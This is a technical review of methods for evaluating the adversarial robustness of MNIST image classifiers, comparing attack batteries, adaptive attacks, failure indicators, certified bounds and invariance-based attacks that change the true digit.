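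Random starting points hardly help. An L2 perturbation of length 2.0, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by 2/28, or about 0.07, which is far short of the threshold. The boundary attack avoids this problem because it starts from a misclassified image, in which many pixels may already be past the threshold.

A network can't easily learn a sudden step, because training relies on gradients too. Two ordinary ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can come close:

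h(x) = [max(0, x − 0.3) − max(0, x − 0.7)] / 0.4

This function is 0 for every x up to 0.3 and 1 for every x from 0.7 upwards. Adversarial training at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 favours this shape because the output stays the same however an attack within that budget changes a blank or fully inked pixel. The first-layer filters that Maini and colleagues found in their vulnerable networks act as thresholds of this general kind. In practice, pixels at the edges of strokes are often grey and not every filter is a threshold, so the gradient is more often misleading than exactly zero.

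If the L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues depends on such thresholds, its accuracy should collapse just above a budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein attacked it using PGD with 100 restarts and measured 87.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, 64.7% at 0.325 and 13.8% at 0.35. These results are consistent with a dependence on thresholds, but any network trained for one budget might weaken sharply beyond it.

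### One network, very different accuracies

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, ran several L2 attacks on three MNIST networks. These are the percentages of the first 500 test images that each network still classified correctly at a budget of 2.0:

| Attack | Ordinary training | L2-trained | L-infinity-trained |
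|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 10.6 | 69.8 | 81.2 |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 2.8 | 67.2 | 53.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 steps | 0.6 | 70.6 | 65.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 steps | 0.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| DeepFool | 1.8 | 79.0 | 91.8 |
| Linear-region attack | 0.2 | 68.0 | 3.2 |

The highest and lowest results differ by at most 12 points on the first two networks, but by 88.6 points on the L-infinity-trained network. Without the last row, an evaluator would probably conclude that L-infinity training gives considerable protection against L2 attacks.

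The group's linear-region attack uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one, so finding the closest misclassified image within a single region is a fairly easy optimisation problem. Like the boundary attack, it starts from images that the network already classifies differently from the target image, in this case training images of five other digits. It moves each one towards the target image until the network's answer changes, then searches up to 500 nearby regions for something closer. On 500 CIFAR-10 images it took about 150 hours, while DeepFool took less than a minute.

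The battery of Schott and colleagues left the L-infinity-trained network with 35% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5. The linear-region attack alone later reduced this to 25.8%, and FAB with 100 restarts reduced it to 12.2%. The groups used different numbers of test images, but sampling error is far too small to explain a drop of more than 20 points. The gap is worrying because the earlier battery was diverse and included the boundary and pointwise attacks.

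FAB's success complicates the idea that gradients are useless on this network, since FAB follows gradients. Croce and Hein's results for the same network in three norms were:

| Norm and budget | Weakest attack | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, one start | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 93.9% (DeepFool) | 87.6% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| L2, 2.0 | 91.6% (DeepFool) | 57.8% | 15.6% | 0.2% |
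| L1, 10 | 96.4% (SparseFool) | 70.3% | 49.3% | 2.4% |

SparseFool is an attack related to DeepFool, designed to change few pixels. The attacks give similar results under L-infinity, as expected if thresholds give real protection there, but their results differ by more than 90 points under L2 and L1.

Croce and Hein attribute FAB's success to its using only the direction of the gradient, so a very small gradient doesn't slow it down. That can't be the whole explanation, because their L2 version of PGD also rescales every gradient to a fixed length. FAB can also go outside the budget during its search and then return, which probably lets it cross thresholds that stop PGD.

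In the comparison by Croce and colleagues, the Carlini-Wagner attack was as much as 62 points behind the best attack on MNIST. Tests on photographs would not have revealed much of this gap, since on CIFAR-10 the attack was never more than 1.8 points behind.

### Why adding attacks may not help

Suppose all the attacks in a battery miss a share b of the vulnerable images for the same reason, and each attack independently misses a share p of the rest. A battery of k attacks then misses

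b + (1 − b) · pᵏ

of the vulnerable images. If p is 0.5 and b is zero, ten attacks miss only 0.1% of them. If b is 0.3, ten attacks miss just over 30%, and a hundred would still miss 30%. Adding attacks reduces only the second term.

Adding many more restarts to PGD can lower accuracy only slightly, even when another attack can lower it much further. At an L2 budget of 2.0, PGD left the L-infinity-trained network with 57.8% accuracy after 100 restarts of 150 steps, and 53.6% after 10,000 restarts of 40 steps. FAB lowered accuracy to 15.6% from a single start.

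Adding an attack that works differently can make b smaller, but an evaluator can't measure b from the results, because vulnerable images that every attack misses look the same as robust ones. Close agreement between attacks isn't reassuring either if they all depend on the same gradients.

### Attacks designed for one defence

One response is to work out why standard attacks might fail on the classifier and design an attack to suit it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no papers on defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences. Nearly all had passed an adaptive evaluation by their inventors, but the new attacks substantially lowered the accuracy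 of all thirteen. Most were no more robust than a baseline model without the defence.

The group contacted the inventors of every defence before publishing. All but one replied, and those who replied accepted that the attacks worked. The group chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. But it chose them before attacking them and reported every result.

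Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers, so the original evaluations did not need better technology. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Some evaluations also used an attack that maximised a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could have ended on an image that the defence classified correctly, however many steps and restarts it used.

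Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because the thirteen defences failed in different ways and no single strategy would have worked against all of them. This is strong evidence against relying on any fixed list of attacks, including AutoAttack, but weaker evidence that automation is impossible. A program that could analyse defences and design attacks for them could use a different strategy for each one.

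The standard battery should be a starting point. The evaluator should write down why each attack might be failing, test that explanation, and publish the attempts that failed as well as the one that succeeded. For an MNIST classifier, the evaluator could start by checking whether the first-layer filters act as thresholds. If they do, the evaluator has a specific reason to distrust gradients and to try attacks that make large changes from the start.

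### Checking the attacks themselves

Some failures show up in results the evaluator already has. Carlini and colleagues list several things that should hold if the attacks are working:

- A larger budget gives a higher success rate.
- With a large enough budget, accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and an attack with no limit succeeds on every image.
- Doubling the number of steps makes almost no difference. If accuracy drops, the original run was too short, and if it rises, something is wrong with the attack.
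- Attacks with many steps do better than attacks with one.
- Gradient-based attacks do better than gradient-free ones, and both do better than random noise. They suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image.
- The same attack succeeds on a similar network without the defence, and on one that the evaluator has deliberately broken.

The L-infinity-trained MNIST network is a hard test for these checks. Its accuracies in the experiment by Croce and colleagues, in percent, were:

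| L2 budget | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 94.8 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 84.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 steps | 88.8 | 77.4 | 65.2 | 55.2 | 48.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 steps | 88.8 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 53.8 | 46.8 |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 87.8 | 74.8 | 53.6 | 24.8 | 6.4 |
| Linear-region attack | 73.6 | 25.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Accuracy under DeepFool barely changes as the budget rises, which should make an evaluator suspicious. SparseFool does even worse in L1, where accuracy stays at 96.4% as the budget rises from 7.5 to 12.5. But PGD passes the budget checks easily. Accuracy under PGD falls steadily to 6.4%, with no sign that the figure at a budget of 2.0 is 50 points too high. The Carlini-Wagner attack passes the check on steps, because ten times as many steps change accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but its figure at a budget of 2.0 is wrong by about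 61 points. All the attacks work on the undefended network, so the software isn't at fault.

Comparing gradient-based with gradient-free attacks exposes this kind of network, as it did the L-infinity-trained network of Maini and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues advise making the comparison image by image as well as on average, since there should be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. They also warn that a useless defence could probably pass every check on their list.

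Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, presented in 2022, turned several such checks into a program that monitors a gradient-based attack while it runs. It looks for six warning signs:

| Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | Part of the classifier has no usable slope |
| The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | The gradient is mostly noise |
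| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | A programming error |
| The best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten steps | Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size |
| The result fools a simplified copy of the classifier but not the classifier itself | The attack ignores part of the defence |
| The attack fails even with no limit on size | The search is stuck where no small step helps |

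The researchers tried the program on seven defences, using 100 test images for each and a mix of MNIST and CIFAR classifiers. The program gave at least one warning for every original evaluation. After the researchers fixed the faults, accuracies fell from between 32% and 95% to between 0% and 9%. The program gave no warnings for an undefended network or for an ordinary adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy. The researchers already knew that most of the seven evaluations were flawed, so the experiment shows that the program can recognise known faults but is weaker evidence of how often it would catch new ones.

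Six more defences, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, also produced a warning. Attacks with no size limit failed on two to ten of the ten images tested for each defence, although an adversarial example must exist when any change is allowed. The defences' published accuracies may therefore be too high.

The program would probably not have caught the L2 problem on MNIST. The gradient there is more often misleading than zero, the Carlini-Wagner attack stops improving, and PGD succeeds on nearly every image once the budget reaches 3.0. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that software has no bugs.

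### Planting mislabelled training examples

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* proposes a test in which the auditor mislabels a few training images before training, for example by labelling a picture of a cat as a dog. After the network has trained with its usual defence, the auditor checks which of the wrong labels it has learned. For each of those images, the auditor then searches for a small perturbation, within the budget, that makes the network predict the true label instead.

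The planted images are not chosen at random. A reference network, trained beforehand on the correct labels, supplies the most plausible wrong label for each image. Let m(x) be the gap between its scores for the right label and that wrong one. The auditor plants the images with the lowest values of

m(x) − ε · ‖∇m(x)‖₁

which estimates how small an attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε could make the gap.

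The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with none on MNIST. These are the CIFAR-10 results for three kinds of adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, with 1% of the training images planted:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Success of an ordinary attack | Wrong labels learned | True labels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
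| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

MART is a form of adversarial training that puts extra weight on misclassified images. The three networks have similar accuracy under attack, but the share of planted images that return to their true labels differs by almost 27 points.

Comparing 91.10% with 36.82% exaggerates the weakness of PGD training. The ordinary attack pushes an image away from its true label, while the audit pushes a mislabelled image back towards the label that most similar images have. The selection rule also favours images that are easy to push to another label. With TRADES, giving random wrong labels to randomly chosen images lowered the recovery rate from 64.29% to 52.27%, still well above the ordinary attack's success rate. But the network had learned only 17.6% of those wrong labels, so the 52.27% covers an unusual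 group of images.

The audit requires training a new network, and planting 1% of the images reduced the clean accuracy of PGD training from 84.22% to 81.16%. It also searches for the perturbations with 20 steps of PGD. On an MNIST network where PGD misses L2 adversarial examples that exist, an L2 version of the audit would probably miss many recoveries, so an evaluator would also need a gradient-free attack. The audit can point to weak spots that don't show up in an average, but it doesn't solve the problem of every attack in the battery failing together.

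The researchers also audited two defences that come with proofs, and recovered no true labels within the distances the proofs covered. Those distances were much shorter for planted images. With randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the image and averages the network's predictions, the mean guaranteed L2 distance was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for planted ones.

### Putting a floor under the result

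A proof can limit how wrong the battery is. Let C be the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verification method has proved that no adversarial example exists within the budget. If U is the battery's union accuracy and R is the true robust accuracy, then

C ≤ R ≤ U

so U can be too high by at most U − C. If the two are close, it no longer matters whether the attacks share a blind spot.

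Croce and Hein (2019) applied this to several norms at once in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. Their proofs use the same linear regions as the linear-region attack. For an image x, let r_B be the distance to the edge of its region, and r_D the distance at which the region's linear formula would change the answer. If r_D is no greater than r_B, the smallest adversarial perturbation has size exactly r_D. Otherwise the formula stops being valid before the answer changes, and the proof shows only that the smallest adversarial perturbation is at least r_B.

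Ordinary training tends to leave images close to the edges of their regions, which makes such guarantees weak. Croce and Hein therefore added a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes both kinds of boundary away from the training images in L1 and L-infinity distance. L2 needs no penalty of its own, for the same geometric reason that E-AT leaves it out. If a network is safe within an L1 distance of 1 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1, those two facts alone guarantee safety only up to an L2 distance of about 0.105. Inside a linear region, the guarantee rises to √(1 × 0.1), or about 0.316.

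They tested MNIST networks on 1,000 images with budgets of 1 for L1, 0.3 for L2 and 0.1 for L-infinity. Attacks in all three norms gave the upper bounds on accuracy, and two existing verification methods gave the lower bounds. Croce and Hein report error rates, which the table converts to accuracies:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Proved accuracy, all three norms | Union accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
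| Ordinary | 99.15% | 0% | 11.5% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 99.13% | 0% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 99.18% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Adversarial, all three norms | 99.20% | 0% | 95.1% |
| MMR-Universal | 96.96% | 79.2% | 87.6% |

The MMR-Universal network's true robust accuracy lies between 79.2% and 87.6%, so the battery overstates it by at most 8.4 points. For the network with adversarial training in all three norms, it could be anywhere from 0% to 95.1%. The 0% doesn't show that this network is weak, because failing to prove that an image is safe leaves open whether a successful attack exists, just as a failed attack does.

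Bounds can also settle a ranking. The MMR-Universal network's proved accuracy is higher than the L2-trained network's accuracy under attack, so it is certainly the more robust of the two on these images and at these budgets. Nobody has proved that the network trained against all three norms is better, though it may well be, since it did better under attack.

The usual MNIST budgets are 10 for L1, 2.0 for L2 and 0.3 for L-infinity. The budgets here are a tenth, less than a sixth and a third of those, so a narrow gap here gives no guarantee at the usual budgets. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof about particular test images doesn't cover other images, and that provable methods usually work only on networks designed for them. Rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic can also invalidate a proof that is correct on paper.

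When attacks and proofs leave some images undecided, the evaluator can use the remaining computing time to run stronger attacks and slower proofs on those images alone. In the MMR-Universal test of 1,000 images, attacks succeeded on 124 (including those the network misclassified without an attack) and proofs showed that 792 were robust, which left 84 undecided.

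## What MNIST results can show

A high union accuracy on MNIST is good evidence that one network resists certain attacks within stated budgets. It does not establish that the training method would also work on photographs or that the network recognizes digits as people do, though researchers often want to draw such conclusions. Some of the most robust MNIST networks do not recognize digits as people do.

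### The case for MNIST

MNIST images are small enough to make thorough testing practical. A CIFAR-10 image has nearly four times as many values and needs a much larger network. Tramèr and Boneh gave their PGD attacks 40 restarts on MNIST but only 20 on CIFAR-10. Exact solvers are also practical on MNIST because a fairly small network can classify digits well.

Critics have called MNIST too easy, partly because rounding its pixels is a good defence against L-infinity attacks, as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out. Tramèr and Boneh replied in 2019 that this defence becomes a handicap when a network must also resist L1 and L2 attacks. Their best union accuracy over the three norms was 52.4%, and they wrote that MNIST "should not be abandoned as a benchmark just yet". Schott and colleagues had already called it "far from being solved". Croce and Hein later reached 57.5%, which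 still leaves more than four images in ten open to attack.

Tramèr and Boneh also argued that failure on such a simple dataset casts doubt on using the same defences for harder tasks. Their CIFAR-10 results weaken this argument. With L1 and L-infinity attacks, their MAX network had a union accuracy of 61.1%, about five points below the best that the single-norm networks' results would allow. On MNIST, the shortfall was 19 points. The comparison is rough, because the CIFAR-10 test left out L2 and used a much smaller L-infinity budget (4/255, about 0.016). But the MNIST networks failed partly because they learned thresholds that suit nearly black-and-white pixels, which may not happen with photographs.

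### Where digits differ from photographs

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten methods for detecting adversarial images and warned that MNIST has "somewhat different security properties than CIFAR". The most effective method on MNIST checks whether a network's internal features for an image resemble those of training images with the same label. It raised the average L2 perturbation an attacker needed from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing. The method was useless on CIFAR-10 because it rated 80% of adversarial images as more typical than the originals.

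Two other methods train a network to detect adversarial images. On MNIST, they caught at least 98% of those made without knowledge of the detector. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant also rejecting 40% of unaltered images.

A method can also help more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Randomly switching off parts of the network raised the perturbation an attack needed from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, which is less than double, but raised it about fivefold on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 perturbations still averaged only 1.1, too small to see. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers never to rely on MNIST alone. Their evidence comes from detection methods, most of which later researchers would consider weak, so it shows that MNIST results can fail to transfer, but not how often.

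Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, compared the datasets more directly. They trained three network designs 20 times on each dataset, and each MNIST network started from the same random weights as a CIFAR-10 partner. To make the networks match, they enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels. They then ran FGSM at eight budgets up to 0.3. If f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε, their robustness score is

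R = [1 / (0.3 · f(0))] · ∫ f(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to 0.3

Dividing by the clean accuracy f(0) stops a network from scoring higher just because its dataset is easier. A network whose accuracy falls in a straight line to zero scores 0.5 whether it starts at 99% or 80%.

The MNIST networks scored higher for all three designs at every stage of training, except the first pass through the data for one design. To find out why, Kunhardt and colleagues blended each digit half and half with a photograph and trained networks to name either the digit or the object in the photograph. Networks that named the digit were generally more robust, even though both groups were trained on the same kind of image. But they were less robust than networks trained on plain digits, so the task and the images both affect robustness.

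FGSM is a weak attack, and none of these networks had a defence. The largest budget is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The experiment shows that the same budget is harder to withstand on one dataset than on the other, but it can't show whether a defence that works on one will work on the other.

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) tested slightly altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that a network retrained on an altered version could have completely different robustness. Some datasets may therefore be too unrepresentative to use as benchmarks for training methods.

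### Which method wins on each dataset

Maini and colleagues trained networks by the same six methods on both datasets, which gives a small test of whether rankings transfer. On CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18 networks and budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. These are the union accuracies:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| MSD | 58.4% | 47.0% |
| MAX | 42.1% | 34.9% |
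| AVG | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| L-infinity only | 3.7% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MSD performs best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the other methods changes. MAX beats AVG on MNIST but loses to it on CIFAR-10, and the best single-norm method changes from L-infinity to L2. The MNIST ranking therefore correctly predicts the best method on CIFAR-10 but not the second best.

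The swap between MAX and AVG may be due more to the tests than to the datasets. Under AutoAttack, the two MNIST networks were less than a point apart. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks, tested in only two norms, also had the opposite order, with MAX 1.7 points ahead of AVG. MSD's lead is more consistent, but if the three multi-norm methods were ranked at random on each dataset, the same one would come first on both a third of the time.

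### Changing the digit itself

Every accuracy under attack given so far relies on the assumption that a perturbation within the budget leaves the true digit unchanged. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). A year later, the same five researchers extended the work to larger budgets and more networks in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020).

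Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an image and h(x) the label that people give it. An ordinary attack looks for a perturbed image x′ that changes f while h stays the same. An invariance attack looks for the reverse:

f(x′) = f(x), h(x′) ≠ h(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

People must still see some digit in x′, so a meaningless smudge doesn't count. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but robust classifiers still label it "3".

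Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people read x as a different digit. If a classifier keeps its answer for every perturbation of x up to a budget above ε*(x), it gives the same answer for two images that people read as different digits, so at least one answer is wrong. A smaller budget avoids this error, but then the classifier may fail on larger perturbations that don't change which digit people see.

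The conflict would disappear under a distance measure that always put two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly, because anyone who had one could store a single example of each digit and label any new image by its nearest example.

The L0 version of the attack works in three steps:

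1. Take the training images of every other digit, and rotate, shift, shear and resize them slightly. Choose the result that differs from the original image in the fewest pixels.
2. Mark the pixels that differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
3. Apply different combinations of clusters to the original. A generative network, trained to produce digits, scores how convincing each result is as the new digit.

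The last step matters because many of the differences are irrelevant. To turn an 8 into a 3, the attack must open the loops on the left but can leave slight differences in the slant of a stroke. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful images differ from the originals in about 26 pixels.

The L-infinity version is simpler. It picks a suitable target, such as a 7 or a 4 for an image of a 1, and moves every pixel towards the target as far as the budget allows. Neither version uses the classifier, so an evaluator can test any number of classifiers on the same altered images.

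### Asking people what they see

Tramèr and colleagues attacked 100 random test images in each norm. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the perturbation limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on the same new digit.

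| Attack | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All of the people agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

Two of the automatic figures may be too high. The table in the 2019 paper gives 55% for the L0 images and 21% for the L-infinity images, but in the paper's text, at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for only 48 of the L0 images and 14 of the L-infinity images. The table probably also counts images where the new digit was the most common answer but fewer than 70% chose it. By the 70% standard, the automatic attack at a budget of 0.3 changed about one digit in seven.

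The hand-made images suggest that the automatic attack misses many possible changes, especially at 0.4, where a person using an image editor succeeded more than twice as often. All these percentages are therefore best read as minimums.

### Robust classifiers on the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues ran several classifiers on the images whose labels had changed. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy under ordinary L-infinity attacks with how often they agreed with people about the automatically altered digits:

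| Classifier | Ordinary attack, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Ordinary attack, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| L-infinity-trained | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| L2-trained | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

The two classifiers that do best under ordinary attacks at 0.3 recognise none of the new digits. Rounding shows why. A stroke drawn at just under half ink is visible to a person but disappears when the classifier rounds it to 0, so a 1 and a faint 4 can become the same image.

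The percentages at 0.3 come from only about 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images and the L2-trained network's 5% is one. The choice of undefended network also matters. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network recognised none of the new L-infinity digits, like most of the robust networks. On the L0 images it agreed with people 54% of the time, slightly less than ABS at 58%, while the undefended ResNet-18 in the 2020 paper scored 80%. Testing the claim that defences make this problem worse therefore requires comparing networks of the same design.

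Tramèr and colleagues made that comparison by training one design with PGD at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. Larger training budgets led to lower agreement with people on the altered digits, and this effect appeared even at budgets below 0.1. Under ordinary PGD at 0.3, the networks trained at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 scored 0%, 6%, 92% and 93%. An evaluator using only ordinary attacks would prefer the network trained at 0.4, although it is one of the worst at detecting that a digit has changed.

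A correct mathematical proof of robustness can guarantee that a network gives the original label to images in which people now see a different digit. One network in the study is proven to keep the correct label on 87% of MNIST test images under any L-infinity perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

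Networks can learn this behaviour without losing clean accuracy because MNIST contains so few unusual digits. For example, the number of pixels above half ink helps to identify an 8, and an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.4 can't easily change that number. People don't recognise an 8 this way, but the test set has too few thin 8s and heavy 3s to noticeably lower the accuracy of a network that does. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, though those trained with large attack budgets still did worse than an undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) tries a more direct remedy, retraining networks on altered digits that ten people had labelled.

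### What this means for a budget of 0.3

Under the usual scoring, a classifier passes if it gives the original label after every attack. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still answers "3" passes and one that correctly answers "5" fails. Adding more attacks makes this problem worse, because a more thorough search is more likely to find a perturbation that changes the actual digit.

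Suppose a classifier always agrees with people, and let v(ε) be the share of test images that a perturbation within budget ε can turn into another digit. The classifier changes its answer on all of those images, so its true robust accuracy under the usual scoring is at most

1 − v(ε)

At an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the hand-made images show that v is at least 88%, so this ideal classifier can score at most about 12%. The network with the proof scores at least 87% under attack, and a network trained with PGD at 0.4 scores 90%. Such scores are far above what perfect digit recognition would allow, so they can't be a sign of good recognition.

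The evidence is less clear at 0.3. The ideal classifier would score at most 79% against the automatic attack, or 86% under the stricter rule, and at most 74% on the hand-made images. After years of attacks in the public contest, the network of Mądry and colleagues still had 88% accuracy. That is above all three limits, but the limits come from samples of 50 or 100 images and have margins of error of roughly 7 to 12 points. The last few points of accuracy at 0.3 may well come from the wrong behaviour. An improvement from 30% to 60% is still meaningful, because most digits keep their labels at that budget.

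Distances between images in a dataset can show that an attack budget is too large, but not that it is small enough. The distances that Risse and colleagues measured between real MNIST images suggested that a budget of 0.3 was safe. But an attacker can create images outside the dataset, and at 0.3 people recognise some of them as different digits.

Jacobsen and colleagues add that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others, so no single budget suits every image. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting accuracy at several budgets below 0.3 and by showing people a sample of the images that fooled the classifier. If people agree with the classifier's new answer, the evaluator should not count it as an error. Tramèr and colleagues published their altered images with the labels people gave them, so it takes only seconds to check a new classifier for the opposite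 error, which is keeping its old answer when people see a different digit. Neither study covers L1 or L2 attacks, so the usual budgets of 10 and 2.0 still need a similar test.

### MNIST in recent papers

Three papers from 2026 show how researchers now use the dataset:

| Paper | Attacks on MNIST | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hummel and colleagues | FGSM, PGD | 0.3 |
| *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 0.4 (FGSM and PGD) |
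| *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* | FGSM, PGD, random noise | 0.5 |

They all include far fewer attacks than the 15 that Maini and colleagues ran in 2020, and none includes a gradient-free attack other than random noise.

A small battery of attacks is enough to support a modest claim. Hummel and colleagues set out to show how attacks work, and they present their simple defence as an illustration, not as evidence of strong protection. Their PGD run is too short for the larger perturbation budgets, so their accuracies are too high. This doesn't affect their main point that an undefended network is easy to fool.

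*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* tests a new kind of classifier, so its claim needs more support. The tests cover many budgets, and the PGD step size grows with the budget, which avoids the problem in Hummel and colleagues' test. But FGSM adds little to PGD, so the L-infinity curve depends almost entirely on one attack. A boundary attack and Square would be obvious additions. The budgets also go up to 0.4 on MNIST, compared with 0.067 on CIFAR-10, and between 0.3 and 0.4 people start to see different digits in a large share of the MNIST images.

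*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* makes the broadest claim, offering advice on which of three pre-trained networks to choose for robustness. These are the lowest accuracies it reports for each network over all the budgets:

| Network | MNIST, noise | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.31% | 36.94% | 31.89% | 23.20% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.68% | 33.24% | 21.23% | 17.60% |
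| MobileNet-V2 | 90.13% | 10.22% | 69.62% | 14.35% |

The paper concludes that MobileNet does well against attacks on MNIST, but two results suggest that the gradient-based attacks were not working properly. FGSM reduces MobileNet's accuracy to the level of guessing, while PGD, which should be stronger, leaves it with almost 70%. On ResNet50, random noise does more damage than either gradient-based attack. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 would also let an attacker turn every image uniformly grey, and no network could keep 70% accuracy against that. Under PGD, MobileNet ranks first on MNIST and last on CIFAR-10, but this is poor evidence of a difference between the datasets because the attacks are so unreliable.

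Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, matched their tests more closely to their claim. They studied classifiers that first fit a small neural network to each input and then classify that network's parameters. These classifiers looked unusually robust under standard attacks, so they designed five attacks specifically for them. They traced much of the apparent robustness to hidden gradients and used gradient-free attacks to look for the limits of that robustness.

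Even a large set of adversarial attacks covers only one kind of failure. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, argues that testing one kind of robustness at a time gives a false sense of security, and recommends also testing classifiers on corrupted images, unfamiliar classes and images with no recognisable content. For MNIST, these could be smudged digits, handwritten letters and random patterns. Schott and colleagues found that the network Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks confidently assigns digits to unrecognisable images. No attack that starts from a real digit would reveal this fault.
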